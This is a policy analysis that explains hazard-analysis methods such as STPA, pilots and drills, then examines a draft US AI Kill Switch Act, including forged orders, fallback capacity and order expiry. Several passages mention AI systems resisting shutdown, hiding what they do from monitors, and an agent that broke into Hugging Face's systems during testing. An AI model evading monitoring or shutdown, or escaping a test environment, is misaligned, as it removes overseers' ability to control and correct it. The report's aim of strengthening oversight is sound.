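In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue that analysing parts separately works only if the parts hardly affect one another. One example is a lithium battery on the Boeing 787. The manufacturer had calculated that a battery cell would vent hot gas once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. A ventilation system was supposed to clear the smoke, but the battery fault also cut power to its valves. The smoke system is best graded "driven by compliance" because the FAA had set conditions on battery gases and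 Boeing chose how to meet them.

STPA, the method that Leveson built, starts from the harm and works down to the parts in four steps.

1. Define the losses to prevent, and the hazardous states of the whole system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back.
3. For each command, find the circumstances in which it would be unsafe.
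4. Work out what could produce an unsafe command, or keep a safe one from being carried out.

The third step uses a checklist of four ways a command can be unsafe. *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (vanHoudt and Thomas, 2025) applies the checklist to software that shuts down a jet engine stuck at high thrust to keep the aircraft from running off the runway.

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
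|---|---|
| It is missing when needed | The engine stays at high thrust while the pilots abandon a take-off |
| It comes when it does harm | The engine shuts down in flight |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The engine shuts down after the aircraft has become too fast to stop on the runway |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The command continues when the crew need to restart the engine |

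In the fourth step, analysts ask how the software could shut down an engine in flight. It would have to register the aircraft as on the ground and the engine as stuck. It treats an engine as stuck when actual thrust is high while pilots are commanding low thrust. But an engine takes a few seconds to slow down, so a pilot who pulls the levers back quickly can produce the same readings with nothing broken. The analysts found that, in certain conditions, three systems could interact to shut down both engines without any failure if a pilot moved the levers faster than usual.

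### The record of STPA

In 2014, Rolls-Royce reported that its engineers had applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to an engine control system that had already passed the standard safety reviews and two years of flight tests. They found 30 more causes of unsafe behaviour and had to make several late design changes (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024, *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*).

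The FAA approved similar systems on other aircraft without STPA. Thomas and Van Houdt report that two of these later shut down both engines unexpectedly, one in 2016 and the other in 2018. Neither incident led to an accident. After the second, the aircraft was stuck on the runway, the crew could not restart the engines, and maintenance staff found no broken part. They report that both incidents happened exactly as STPA had predicted.

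The shutdown software seems to be "driven by compliance". The FAA guidance document *AC 25.901-1* explains that no single failure in an engine installation may cause a catastrophe, and it lists uncontrollable high thrust among the dangers to consider. It does not require the engine to shut itself down.

This is good evidence that STPA can find flaws that other methods miss, but it comes from people with a stake in the method, including Thomas, who also co-wrote the handbook. A later incident is also more likely to match a predicted cause when the list has 30 of them, and nobody has published how many STPA warnings never matched a real problem. The FAA also had experts from five aviation bodies try the method, and 69% of them thought it would catch the problems of the 737 MAX more reliably than current practice, but they already knew how those aircraft had crashed.

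An independent comparison from 2019 gives a reason to use both System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and the older Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA). Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues applied both methods to a car's collision-avoidance system, and FMEA found more component failures while STPA found more software errors. Leveson and Thomas make a stronger claim for STPA, writing that in every comparison it found everything the older methods found, and more, at lower cost.

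STPA also has blind spots. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control structure does not usually show which parts are close together or how a fire would spread, so analysts could easily have missed the emergency beacon that set fire to a 787 at Heathrow. The results also depend on the team, which needs a facilitator with years of practice. In *Developing STPA Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) reports that a stricter version of STPA's fourth step gives more repeatable results but takes longer to teach.

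A hazard analysis takes little time compared with making a law. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a trial at Google in which two engineers found defects while working part-time for five months. Doing the analysis first would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

### STPA for rules and for AI

A control structure can include a legislature, a regulator and a company as well as machines. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) has a section on social systems. Thomas and Van Houdt mention that EASA has used STPA in making aviation rules, but they do not describe what the analysis found.

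de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, give a fuller account of a public system. They studied software that a Dutch city uses to advise caseworkers on who qualifies for welfare benefits. Eight people took part, from the city, ombudsmen's offices and civil society groups, and six of them mapped the system in three-hour workshops. The analysis turned up several ways for the safeguards to fail:

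- Caseworkers may have to justify in writing any decision that departs from the software's advice, which gives them a reason to agree with it.
- Staff may handle complaints one at a time, so nobody notices that many of them have the same cause.
- The city's rights assessment gave no error rate and called errors "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them, so an outsider has little evidence with which to challenge the software.

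These are plausible scenarios, not harms that anyone observed. The human review is best graded "driven by compliance", because EU data-protection law restricts decisions made by software alone and the city chose to give caseworkers the final say. The ombudsmen's staff also made a fair criticism of the exercise. They were more interested in how the system affects a citizen than in how it works, and one of them pointed out that the map contained only one human connection, between citizen and caseworker.

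Researchers have only recently begun to apply STPA to the most advanced AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses it to sort the possible causes of people losing control of an AI system. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives conditions that a developer must maintain. One is that safeguards match or exceed a model's actual capabilities "at all times". If a law fixes the list of safeguards, this condition could fail as soon as a more capable model comes out. However, both works analyse AI systems rather than the laws that govern them.

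### Simulations, drills and deliberate faults

A simulation can show how a large group of people or machines would react to a rule at the same time. In the late 1990s, the consultancy BiosGroup built a model of the Nasdaq stock market in which artificial traders learned from their results. Nasdaq wanted to know what would happen if it reduced the tick size, the smallest step by which a price can change. In the model, very small ticks could make it harder for the market to settle on a price and so widen the gap between buying and selling prices. When Nasdaq switched to one-cent ticks in 2001, the gap narrowed. The simulation had identified a possible effect, but Nasdaq could not know from it whether real traders would produce that effect.

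Drills use real people and equipment. Hurricane Sandy closed the US stock markets for two days in October 2012, partly because many brokers had never tested the New York Stock Exchange's plan for trading without its floor. In 2014, the SEC adopted Regulation SCI, which requires exchanges to test their disaster-recovery plans with important members at least once a year and to coordinate these tests across the industry. Holding the main industry test on a Saturday protects real trading, but the test cannot reproduce a weekday's volume or a panic.

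Recovery equipment can also cause an outage. On 24 January 2023, a manual error in setting up the NYSE's disaster-recovery system at the start of the day caused the exchange to skip many of its opening auctions. Share prices of large companies swung wildly, and the exchange cancelled thousands of trades in more than 250 stocks. The failure best fits the grade "driven by compliance", because Regulation SCI requires backup capacity but lets exchanges decide how to run it.

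Cyberattack exercises are usually tabletop discussions that last a day or two. They mostly reveal gaps in communication and authority, not technical faults. US banks set up Sheltered Harbor in 2015 after the Hamilton Series, a set of exercises they held with the government. Its members store a protected copy of customers' account data every night, so another institution can restore access if a bank's own systems are destroyed. Nobody knows yet how well this would work after a real attack on a large bank.

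Engineers can also cause failures on purpose, a method called fault injection. Netflix uses software that switches off its own servers during working hours, and it practises moving traffic away from an entire region. Because of this rehearsal, Netflix had only a brief disruption when Amazon's cloud service failed in part of the United States in September 2015. Netflix adopted the practice voluntarily. The FAA's engine guidance lists fault injection among the ways to check that two safeguards are independent, and OpenAI promised such tests after its telemetry outage in December 2024.

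A fault-injection test can take minutes, although making a system safe enough to test may take years. Fault injection finds only the failures that somebody thinks to inject, and a badly planned test can cause an outage. Still, before requiring a feature, a regulator could learn a lot by asking a few companies to install it and then make it fail on purpose.

### Trying a rule on part of a market

The SEC tested a rule directly in its tick size pilot. Some members of Congress hoped that wider price steps, or ticks, would make trading small companies' shares more profitable and so encourage dealers to support them. Starting in October 2016, the exchanges used five-cent ticks for about 1,200 small companies' shares, chosen at random and divided into three groups with different rules. Similar shares kept one-cent ticks for comparison.

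Dealers and investors offered more shares at the best prices, but the gap between buying and selling prices widened, so many investors paid more to trade. The harm was greatest for shares whose gap had been less than five cents. The SEC let the pilot end in September 2018 and did not make the wider ticks permanent.

Random selection made it unlikely that something else had caused the difference. But the process took more than four years from the SEC's first order. It also could not show whether wider ticks would persuade more companies to list their shares, because a company deciding whether to go public has little reason to rely on a rule that may end in two years.

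The "limit up-limit down" plan, which pauses trading in individual stocks, was also a pilot from 2013 to 2019. It started with the most heavily traded stocks and soon covered the whole market, so there was no comparison group. But the pilot ran long enough to include the repeated pauses of August 2015, and the exchanges amended the plan before it became permanent.

A regulatory sandbox lets companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with relief from penalties. Britain's financial regulator opened a well-known one in 2016. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues later found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering it. This is evidence that the sandbox helped the firms, but it does not show whether the financial rules were good.

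The EU AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with others. Amendments agreed this year moved the deadline from August 2026 to August 2027. While in a sandbox, a company will not be fined for breaking the Act if it follows the authority's guidance in good faith.

A regulatory sandbox mostly tests the product. It tests the rule only if the regulator records where the rule is unclear, impossible to follow or harmful, and can then change it. Spain came closer to this than most. It chose 12 high-risk AI systems for its sandbox in 2025 and used the experience to write 16 guides to complying with the EU AI Act. The guides can clarify a requirement but cannot remove one that causes a new failure. A better test would compare systems with and without the required feature, including when that feature fails.

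### Impact assessments and public comment

Governments already examine most important rules before adopting them. US agencies must estimate the costs and benefits of their most significant rules, and the European Commission prepares similar impact assessments. An assessment commonly takes months, and the public then often has 30 to 60 days to comment on a proposed US rule.

These procedures are better suited to predicting costs than to predicting technical interactions. In 2000, Winston Harrington and colleagues compared predicted and actual costs for 28 environmental and workplace rules and found that regulators had overestimated the total cost of about half. Nobody appears to have made a similar count of the new failure modes that assessments caught or missed.

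Public comment can bring out an interaction that somebody already knows about. The CAA, the UK's aviation regulator, published a consultation paper about an engine in which one malfunctioning processor could both cause a surge of thrust and disable the protection against it. Regulators need to hear about common-cause failures like this, but the company applying for approval had already found the flaw, so the consultation only publicised it.

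Regulators can hear about a danger and still discount it. Carmakers warned from the early 1970s that air bags could kill small children, but officials expected manufacturers to design around the problem. They also had some reason to doubt an industry that was fighting the rule. An agency could more easily tell a real hazard from a lobbying argument if it required commenters to submit the test or failure scenario behind each warning.

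### Why small trials miss rare emergencies

In December 1976, the US transport secretary, William Coleman, declined to require air bags and proposed a demonstration with up to 500,000 cars instead. If the 1995 models' rate of 0.539 child deaths per million vehicle-years had applied to 500,000 cars over two years, then

chance of at least one child's death = 1 − e^(−0.539) ≈ 0.42

Even a trial this large would more likely than not have missed the problem. The true chance of detecting it might have been higher, because more children rode in the front seat in the 1970s.

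Adding more units to a trial helps only if emergencies affect them separately. Suppose a city has a major blackout in 5% of years. A two-year trial of robotaxis there has about a 90% chance (0.95²) of missing a blackout, whether it includes ten cars or a thousand. To have a 95% chance of including one, the trial would have to last about 58 years. A small trial can also miss a failure that depends on scale. A thousand German rooftop solar systems set to disconnect at the same grid frequency would have caused no trouble, however long the trial lasted.

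A trial in calm conditions may not show how a rule change will work in a crisis. In 2005 the SEC suspended an old restriction on short selling for about 1,000 stocks. Short sellers sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. The trial showed little harm, so the SEC abolished the restriction for all stocks in July 2007. Share prices crashed the following year, and in 2010 the SEC introduced a new restriction for stocks that fall by 10% in a day. It is not clear that abolishing the old rule made the crash worse, but the trial could not have settled the question because the market was calm.

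Opponents who adapt are even harder to include in a trial. An attacker who finds a weakness during the trial gains more by waiting to exploit it until the law has put the same feature everywhere. Random testing is unlikely to find the weakness first. If one input in 10 million triggers it, 100,000 random tests have about a 1% chance of finding it. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an experiment in which Uesato and colleagues searched for inputs that would make an AI system fail, and found failures that random noise would almost never have produced. Paying skilled testers to break a required feature is therefore more useful than running a longer trial.

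Lawmakers can make up for some of what a trial misses by writing four provisions into the rule:

- **Staged start dates** limit the damage from a flaw, provided that somebody measures the results and can pause the next stage.
- **A tested fallback** keeps a service running when the required feature fails. The test has to include many failures at once, since a fallback that can handle one stranded robotaxi may not cope with hundreds.
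- **Independent accident investigation** allows somebody other than the rule's author to blame the rule. France's BEA could criticise the cockpit door standard partly because it had not written it.
- **A duty to revise** keeps a known flaw from lasting for decades. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to report on how the law is working by August 2029 and every four years after that, which is a long interval for AI, and a duty to report is weaker than a duty to act.

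### When testing becomes a reason to wait

Testing has a cost of its own if people go unprotected in the meantime. Let B be the harm that the rule would prevent in a year, D the delay in years, p the chance that the test finds a serious flaw, and L the harm avoided by finding it early. The delay is worthwhile if

pL > BD

If a rule would save 100 lives a year, delaying it six months for a test would lose 50. If the test has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, the delay is worthwhile only if the flaw would have killed more than 500 people. Few of the failures described here were that deadly, so delaying a good rule to test it would often lose more lives than it saves. But a paper analysis adds almost no delay if it is done while the public is commenting on the draft, and an agency can run many drills before the rule takes effect.

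Opponents of a rule can also ask for more testing in order to stop it. Coleman's successor cancelled the air bag demonstration in 1977 and required automatic protection, but the next administration withdrew the requirement in 1981. The Supreme Court found the withdrawal arbitrary in 1983, and the requirement began to apply with model year 1987 cars. The proposed trial was only one of several causes of the delay, but it would have postponed any requirement for years and, on the figures above, would probably not have revealed the danger to children.

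Companies have an advantage in such disputes because they hold most of the technical information. The aviation experts in Thomas and Van Houdt's study noted that a company has little reason to tell a regulator about hazards a new method uncovers, since doing so can lengthen its own approval process. However, companies have a strong incentive to publicise hazards in rules they dislike. A duty to share all test results, favourable or not, would reduce this imbalance.

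A fixed deadline limits how long testing can delay a rule. The law could set a starting date that the regulator may postpone once, for a stated period, if it publishes evidence of a specific flaw. If the tests are late or inconclusive, the rule would take effect anyway. This could occasionally put a flawed rule into force, so a deadline works best with a staged start and the power to suspend a single feature.

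An urgent danger may justify an interim rule. In October 2001, a month after the hijackings, the FAA let airlines immediately strengthen cockpit doors with temporary devices such as bars. It issued the permanent standard in January 2002 and gave airlines until April 2003 to comply. In those 15 months, three times the length of Google's trial of STPA, analysts could have studied what would happen if the person who locked the door was the danger.

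## What does such a test find in the AI Kill Switch Act?

The AI Kill Switch Act suits analysis on paper because it is still a draft. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent built on its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As of late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee and no amended text was public. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends in January. If that fails, he can reintroduce it next term from a stronger position, because Democrats will control the House and have elected him to their fourth-highest post there.

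### What the bill requires

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company that operates the system must also offer it to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Within 90 days of enactment, the cybersecurity agency CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would have to write rules requiring these companies to be able to:

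- stop inference, the process by which a model produces its answers
- cut off users' access
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut the system down

Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps once it determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. One kind of covered incident is unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. The others are interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a system hiding what it can do or is doing from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Nothing that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing" counts. Companies would have 15 days after learning of an incident to report it.

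When CISA writes the rules, it must consider graduated measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability, or moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. It must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, but it does not have to act on either consideration. The bill also calls for voluntary standards on how to shut a system down, but these are due 180 days after enactment, three months after the binding rules.

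A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and telemetry, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has obeyed. CISA then checks that it has, for example by audit or inspection. The company can petition for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order stays in force in the meantime. Fines can reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the section on emergency orders.

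### Speed, central authority and evidence

Supporters say the bill would fill a gap in the law. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, says that developers currently have no duty to keep a working means of intervention, and that the government "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models in June. A dedicated law would at least name the official in charge and give the company a way to appeal. Speed also matters, since Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, expects that advanced systems will soon be able to run cyberattacks at machine speed.

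With a central authority, a stop would not depend on developers, who have financial reasons to delay it. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes RAND's Michael Vermeer, who thinks that a switch would be trivial to build in simple cases but that companies have little incentive to use it. A single federal office would also spare companies conflicting state orders.

Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. Few people oppose having a switch, and the poll reveals little about who should control it. Critics focus on that control. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's argument, made about the June order, that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent standard for using it. The bill supplies part of a standard by listing the incidents that justify an order,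 but it is weaker on evidence. The Secretary of Homeland Security must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but the bill sets no standard of proof and doesn't require the Secretary to show the company the evidence. The Secretary must report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline.

Other critics doubt that a switch is the right priority. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, reports that Bill Gates would rather require monitoring, because AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist shutdown. If he is right, the duty to have a switch burdens companies little, and officials would need monitoring to know when to use it, so the two measures are more compatible than he suggests. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), written by lawyers and technologists for the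 Washington Examiner, recommends rigorous testing, security by design and resilience instead. It also warns that a switch would create new dangers for critical infrastructure, a claim that a hazard analysis can examine.

### From Homeland Security to the public

The analysis below is this report's own, and its scenarios are hypothetical. It uses STPA, starting with the two losses to prevent: harm from a dangerous AI system that nobody stops, and harm from suddenly losing a system that people depend on.

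| Who | What they can do | What the bill ensures they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Order the developer to limit or stop a system | That an incident occurred, and that the developer obeyed |
| Developer | Limit or stop the model, or ask the host to | The order |
| Cloud host | Cut off servers, accounts or network links | Nothing, unless it is a covered company or user itself |
| Business user | Switch to a fallback | That there is an order, where notice is practicable |
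| Affected public | Complain or go elsewhere | Nothing |

Little information about a command's effects travels back up this chain. Homeland Security would learn whether the system had stopped, but not whether the shutdown had also stopped an emergency room from operating.

The bill also may not cover the company that hosts an AI system. Feldgoise and colleagues list questions that any shutdown order has to answer, including where the incident originates, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, and who controls that measure. Sometimes a cloud company will control it. The bill covers a cloud company only if the company meets the revenue test for the system in question, so officials might have to send the order to a developer, which would then have to contact the host.

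STPA's four kinds of unsafe command apply to the order as follows.

| Unsafe command | How it could arise under the bill |
|---|---|
| No order when one is needed | The system or the incident falls outside the definitions |
| A wrong order | Somebody forges it, or it stops far more than necessary |
| An order too early or too late | Users have no fallback ready, or officials learn of the incident after two weeks |
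| A stop that ends too soon or lasts too long | Nothing in the bill sets a test for restoring the system |

### The incident that the bill might miss

The bill may not cover either the Hugging Face breach or the weakness that led to the June suspension, though Lieu's office presents it as an answer to both. Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. An agent that has broken into another company is hardly still in the "controlled environment" that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires, but the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company's lawyers could argue that the term applies. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, which may explain the poor fit.

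The June case fails instead because nobody had publicly reported an incident of the kind the bill lists. The model was also too new. Read literally, the revenue test counts only what a company earned from that particular system in the previous calendar year, so a model launched in June 2026 would have earned nothing in 2025 and could not be covered until January 2027 at the earliest. This gap leaves out new models, whose faults are least known. CISA could close it by rule, since the bill lets the agency update the definition of a covered company.

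Reports may also come too late. OpenAI has adopted a much faster rule for itself since the breach. Its staff must pause a suspicious agent unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false (Scribner, 2026, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*). That default makes sense in a laboratory, where a needless pause may ruin one experiment, but would be reckless for a service with millions of users. Homeland Security still needs reports before the fifteenth day.

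Three amendments would help. The revenue test should count everything a company earns from its AI systems, so that a new model is covered from launch. The exclusion for testing should end when a system reaches beyond its test environment. And companies should send a two-line notice within 24 hours and the full report later.

To test the definitions, CISA could give ten short case histories, including the two from this summer, to three separate groups of officials and company lawyers. The definitions would pass if all three groups agreed in at least nine cases on whether Homeland Security may issue an order.

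### A forged or mistaken order

The bill does not specify how a company can tell that an order is genuine. The fine for ignoring a real one could reach $20 million a day, so an employee who receives a convincing message at night has good reason to obey it before checking that it is real. If Homeland Security issued one real order every five years and attackers sent one convincing forgery a year, five out of every six apparent orders would be fake.

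Something similar happened in 2021, when Apple and Meta gave customers' addresses and phone numbers to hackers posing as police officers with emergency requests, according to a 2022 Bloomberg report. US law allowed the companies to answer such requests but did not require them to, so the case is a "voluntary counterpart". Obeying a forged shutdown order would be "driven by compliance", because the bill would require the switch and leave the company to protect it.

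A real official can also send a false order. In January 2018 a state employee in Hawaii sent the whole population a false warning of an incoming missile. The correction took 38 minutes, partly because nobody had prepared one. Hawaii ran its alert system by choice, so this is another "voluntary counterpart".

Congress could require two named officials to digitally sign each order, which would have to identify the exact model version and the action to take. The company would confirm the order through a second channel, with no fine for the first ten minutes of checking. Homeland Security would keep a signed cancellation ready. Requiring signatures creates a new failure mode, since an official who loses a key cannot send a genuine order, so each signer needs a deputy.

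In the exercise, staff who control an isolated copy of the system receive genuine and forged orders without warning. A company passes if it carries out every genuine order within 15 minutes and rejects every forged one. Five forgeries would be too few, because even a company that obeyed 45% of them would have a 5% chance of rejecting all five (0.55⁵). If a company rejects 30 in a row, it probably obeys fewer than 10% of forgeries.

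A stop can even occur without an order. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that chips could be made to run only while a message from the authorities arrives every minute. A site would then need 525,600 messages a year. If one in a million went missing at random and a single missing message stopped the chips, the site would have about a 41% chance of at least one spurious stop each year. The bill does not require this design, and the rules should discourage it unless the chips can tolerate a long series of lost messages.

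### Fines that favour the broadest stop

Homeland Security's order must be proportionate to the incident. A company's response need not be, because the bill punishes stopping too little and attaches no penalty to stopping too much. The smallest company it covers earns $500 million a year from its system, or

$500 million / 365 ≈ $1.4 million a day

If officials order such a company to suspend the accounts involved in an incident, it can try to identify them and risk missing some, or it can shut the system down for everyone. A full shutdown is cheaper if the company expects more than about a 7% chance (1.4/20) of receiving the maximum fine for missing some. This calculation leaves out its customers' losses. A company that earns $10 billion a year from its system would lose about $27 million a day in a shutdown, which is more than the fine, so the incentive is strongest for the smaller covered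 companies.

This calculation somewhat exaggerates the danger, because officials would have to hold a hearing before imposing a fine and consider the company's good faith, and a full shutdown may drive customers away permanently. But Anthropic made the same choice in June, also under threat of penalties. A needlessly broad stop under the bill would be "driven by compliance".

The remedy is a safe harbour. A company that promptly carries out the narrowest measure named in the order, and reports how many targets it may have missed, should owe no fine for the first 24 hours. During that time Homeland Security could still order something broader. The order should also explain why a narrower measure would not work.

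Companies can rehearse this on the live service with 1,000 test accounts, 100 of which behave in ways that mark them as dangerous. A company passes if it suspends at least 99 of those 100 and no more than 9 of the other 900 within 30 minutes.

### Hospitals and cyber defenders without a model

A genuine, well-aimed shutdown order can still hurt people. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the problem for businesses, which would suddenly lose an important tool unless they had another model ready. The loss could also endanger people if a hospital uses the AI to sort emergency patients, or a security team uses it to watch a power company's network. The harm would be "required by law", since the AI company would be doing exactly what the order demanded.

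The bill addresses this danger at the wrong stage. CISA must consider critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, but the Secretary does not have to consider it when issuing an order. "Proportionate" refers only to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The duty to notify users begins after the order arrives, so users may not be notified until after the outage.

An attacker could exploit this. Suppose a hostile government wants to break into American water companies whose defenders all use the same model. It could use stolen accounts to make that model cause a covered incident elsewhere, wait for Homeland Security to shut the model down, and then attack. This scenario supports the Washington Examiner critics' point about new dangers, but not their headline's prediction that a kill switch will cause doomsday.

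A blanket exemption for hospitals and defenders would be a mistake, because an out-of-control system could keep running where it could do the most harm. Instead, critical users should register in advance, state how long they can work without the model, and test that claim. When officials shut a model down, registered users would move immediately to a restricted fallback that can answer questions but cannot act on its own. Homeland Security would also have to consult a duty officer for the affected sector before issuing the order or, in an emergency, within an hour after it.

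*Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) urges organisations to plan for a shutdown, but planning alone will not reveal whether the plan works, since it can rely on staff who left years ago. A better exercise is to cut off the model for four hours at a group of volunteer hospitals and security teams, without telling staff when, and with observers who can restore it. Hospitals should begin with simulated patients. They pass if no urgent patient waits longer than the hospital's normal limit, and the security teams pass if they find every planted intrusion within their usual time.

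### Everybody moves to the same fallback

The next scenario begins where the last one seems to have gone well. Users lose a model, switch to another, and overload it. Suppose that company A handles 40% of all AI traffic and its rivals the other 60%, with room for a fifth more. If officials stop A's models, then

spare capacity = 0.2 × 60 = 12

traffic with nowhere to go = 40 − 12 = 28

in percentage points of all traffic. Seven in ten of A's requests would go unanswered, or the rivals' own customers would suffer as well. The order would have coupled companies that had nothing to do with the incident.

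A small example may already have occurred. On 4 June 2024, ChatGPT failed, and two rivals, Claude and Perplexity, had trouble the same morning. Journalists suspected that a rush of ChatGPT users had caused the rivals' trouble, but nobody confirmed it. No authority had ordered ChatGPT to shut down, so this would be a "voluntary counterpart".

Switching to an earlier version of the same model avoids the rush to competitors, but the earlier version may have the same fault. If the new version has learned to hide its actions from monitors, the old one may have too. The bill lists backups and earlier versions among the measures CISA should consider, but doesn't address whether they have enough capacity or share the same weakness. An overload or repeated fault after an order would be "driven by compliance", since the companies choose the fallback.

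Requiring rivals to keep enough spare capacity for all of A's traffic would be very expensive, but critical users need much less. If they account for a twentieth of A's traffic, they need 2 of the 12 spare points, so the rules could guarantee that they get spare capacity first. Before anyone moves to an earlier version, the developer should try to reproduce the incident on it. If that would take days, the earlier version could run without the power to act on its own until the test is finished.

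To test capacity, the companies would send the fallbacks artificial traffic equal to what the fallbacks would inherit, during the busiest hour of the week. The arrangement passes if every critical request succeeds and no more than 1% of requests from the fallbacks' existing customers fail. To check for a shared fault, testers would plant a known defect in a test model and ask the developer which earlier versions are safe. Wrongly calling even one version safe counts as a failure.

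### An order with no end date

Nothing in the bill makes an order expire. A company has 48 hours to petition the department that issued the order, and the department has five days to answer. If it does not answer, the petition fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court, but the court has no deadline. A mistaken order could easily last more than a week, which is a long time for a hospital.

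A fixed end date creates the opposite hazard. A dangerous system could come back because somebody forgot to renew the order. The order should lapse after 72 hours unless Homeland Security renews it, so both signers should get an automatic reminder. To renew it, the department would have to show its evidence to the company and to an independent technical panel. This answers much of the critics' question about evidence without delaying the first order, which officials may have to issue before they know everything. The system should then return in stages, with its power to act on its own restored last.

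The officials who lift the order need practice as much as those who issue it. An exercise could give two teams of officials seemingly identical case files and requests to restore a model. The developer has repaired the fault in the first team's case but has only silenced the alarm in the second's. The procedure passes if the first team restores the model within the 72 hours and the second team refuses.
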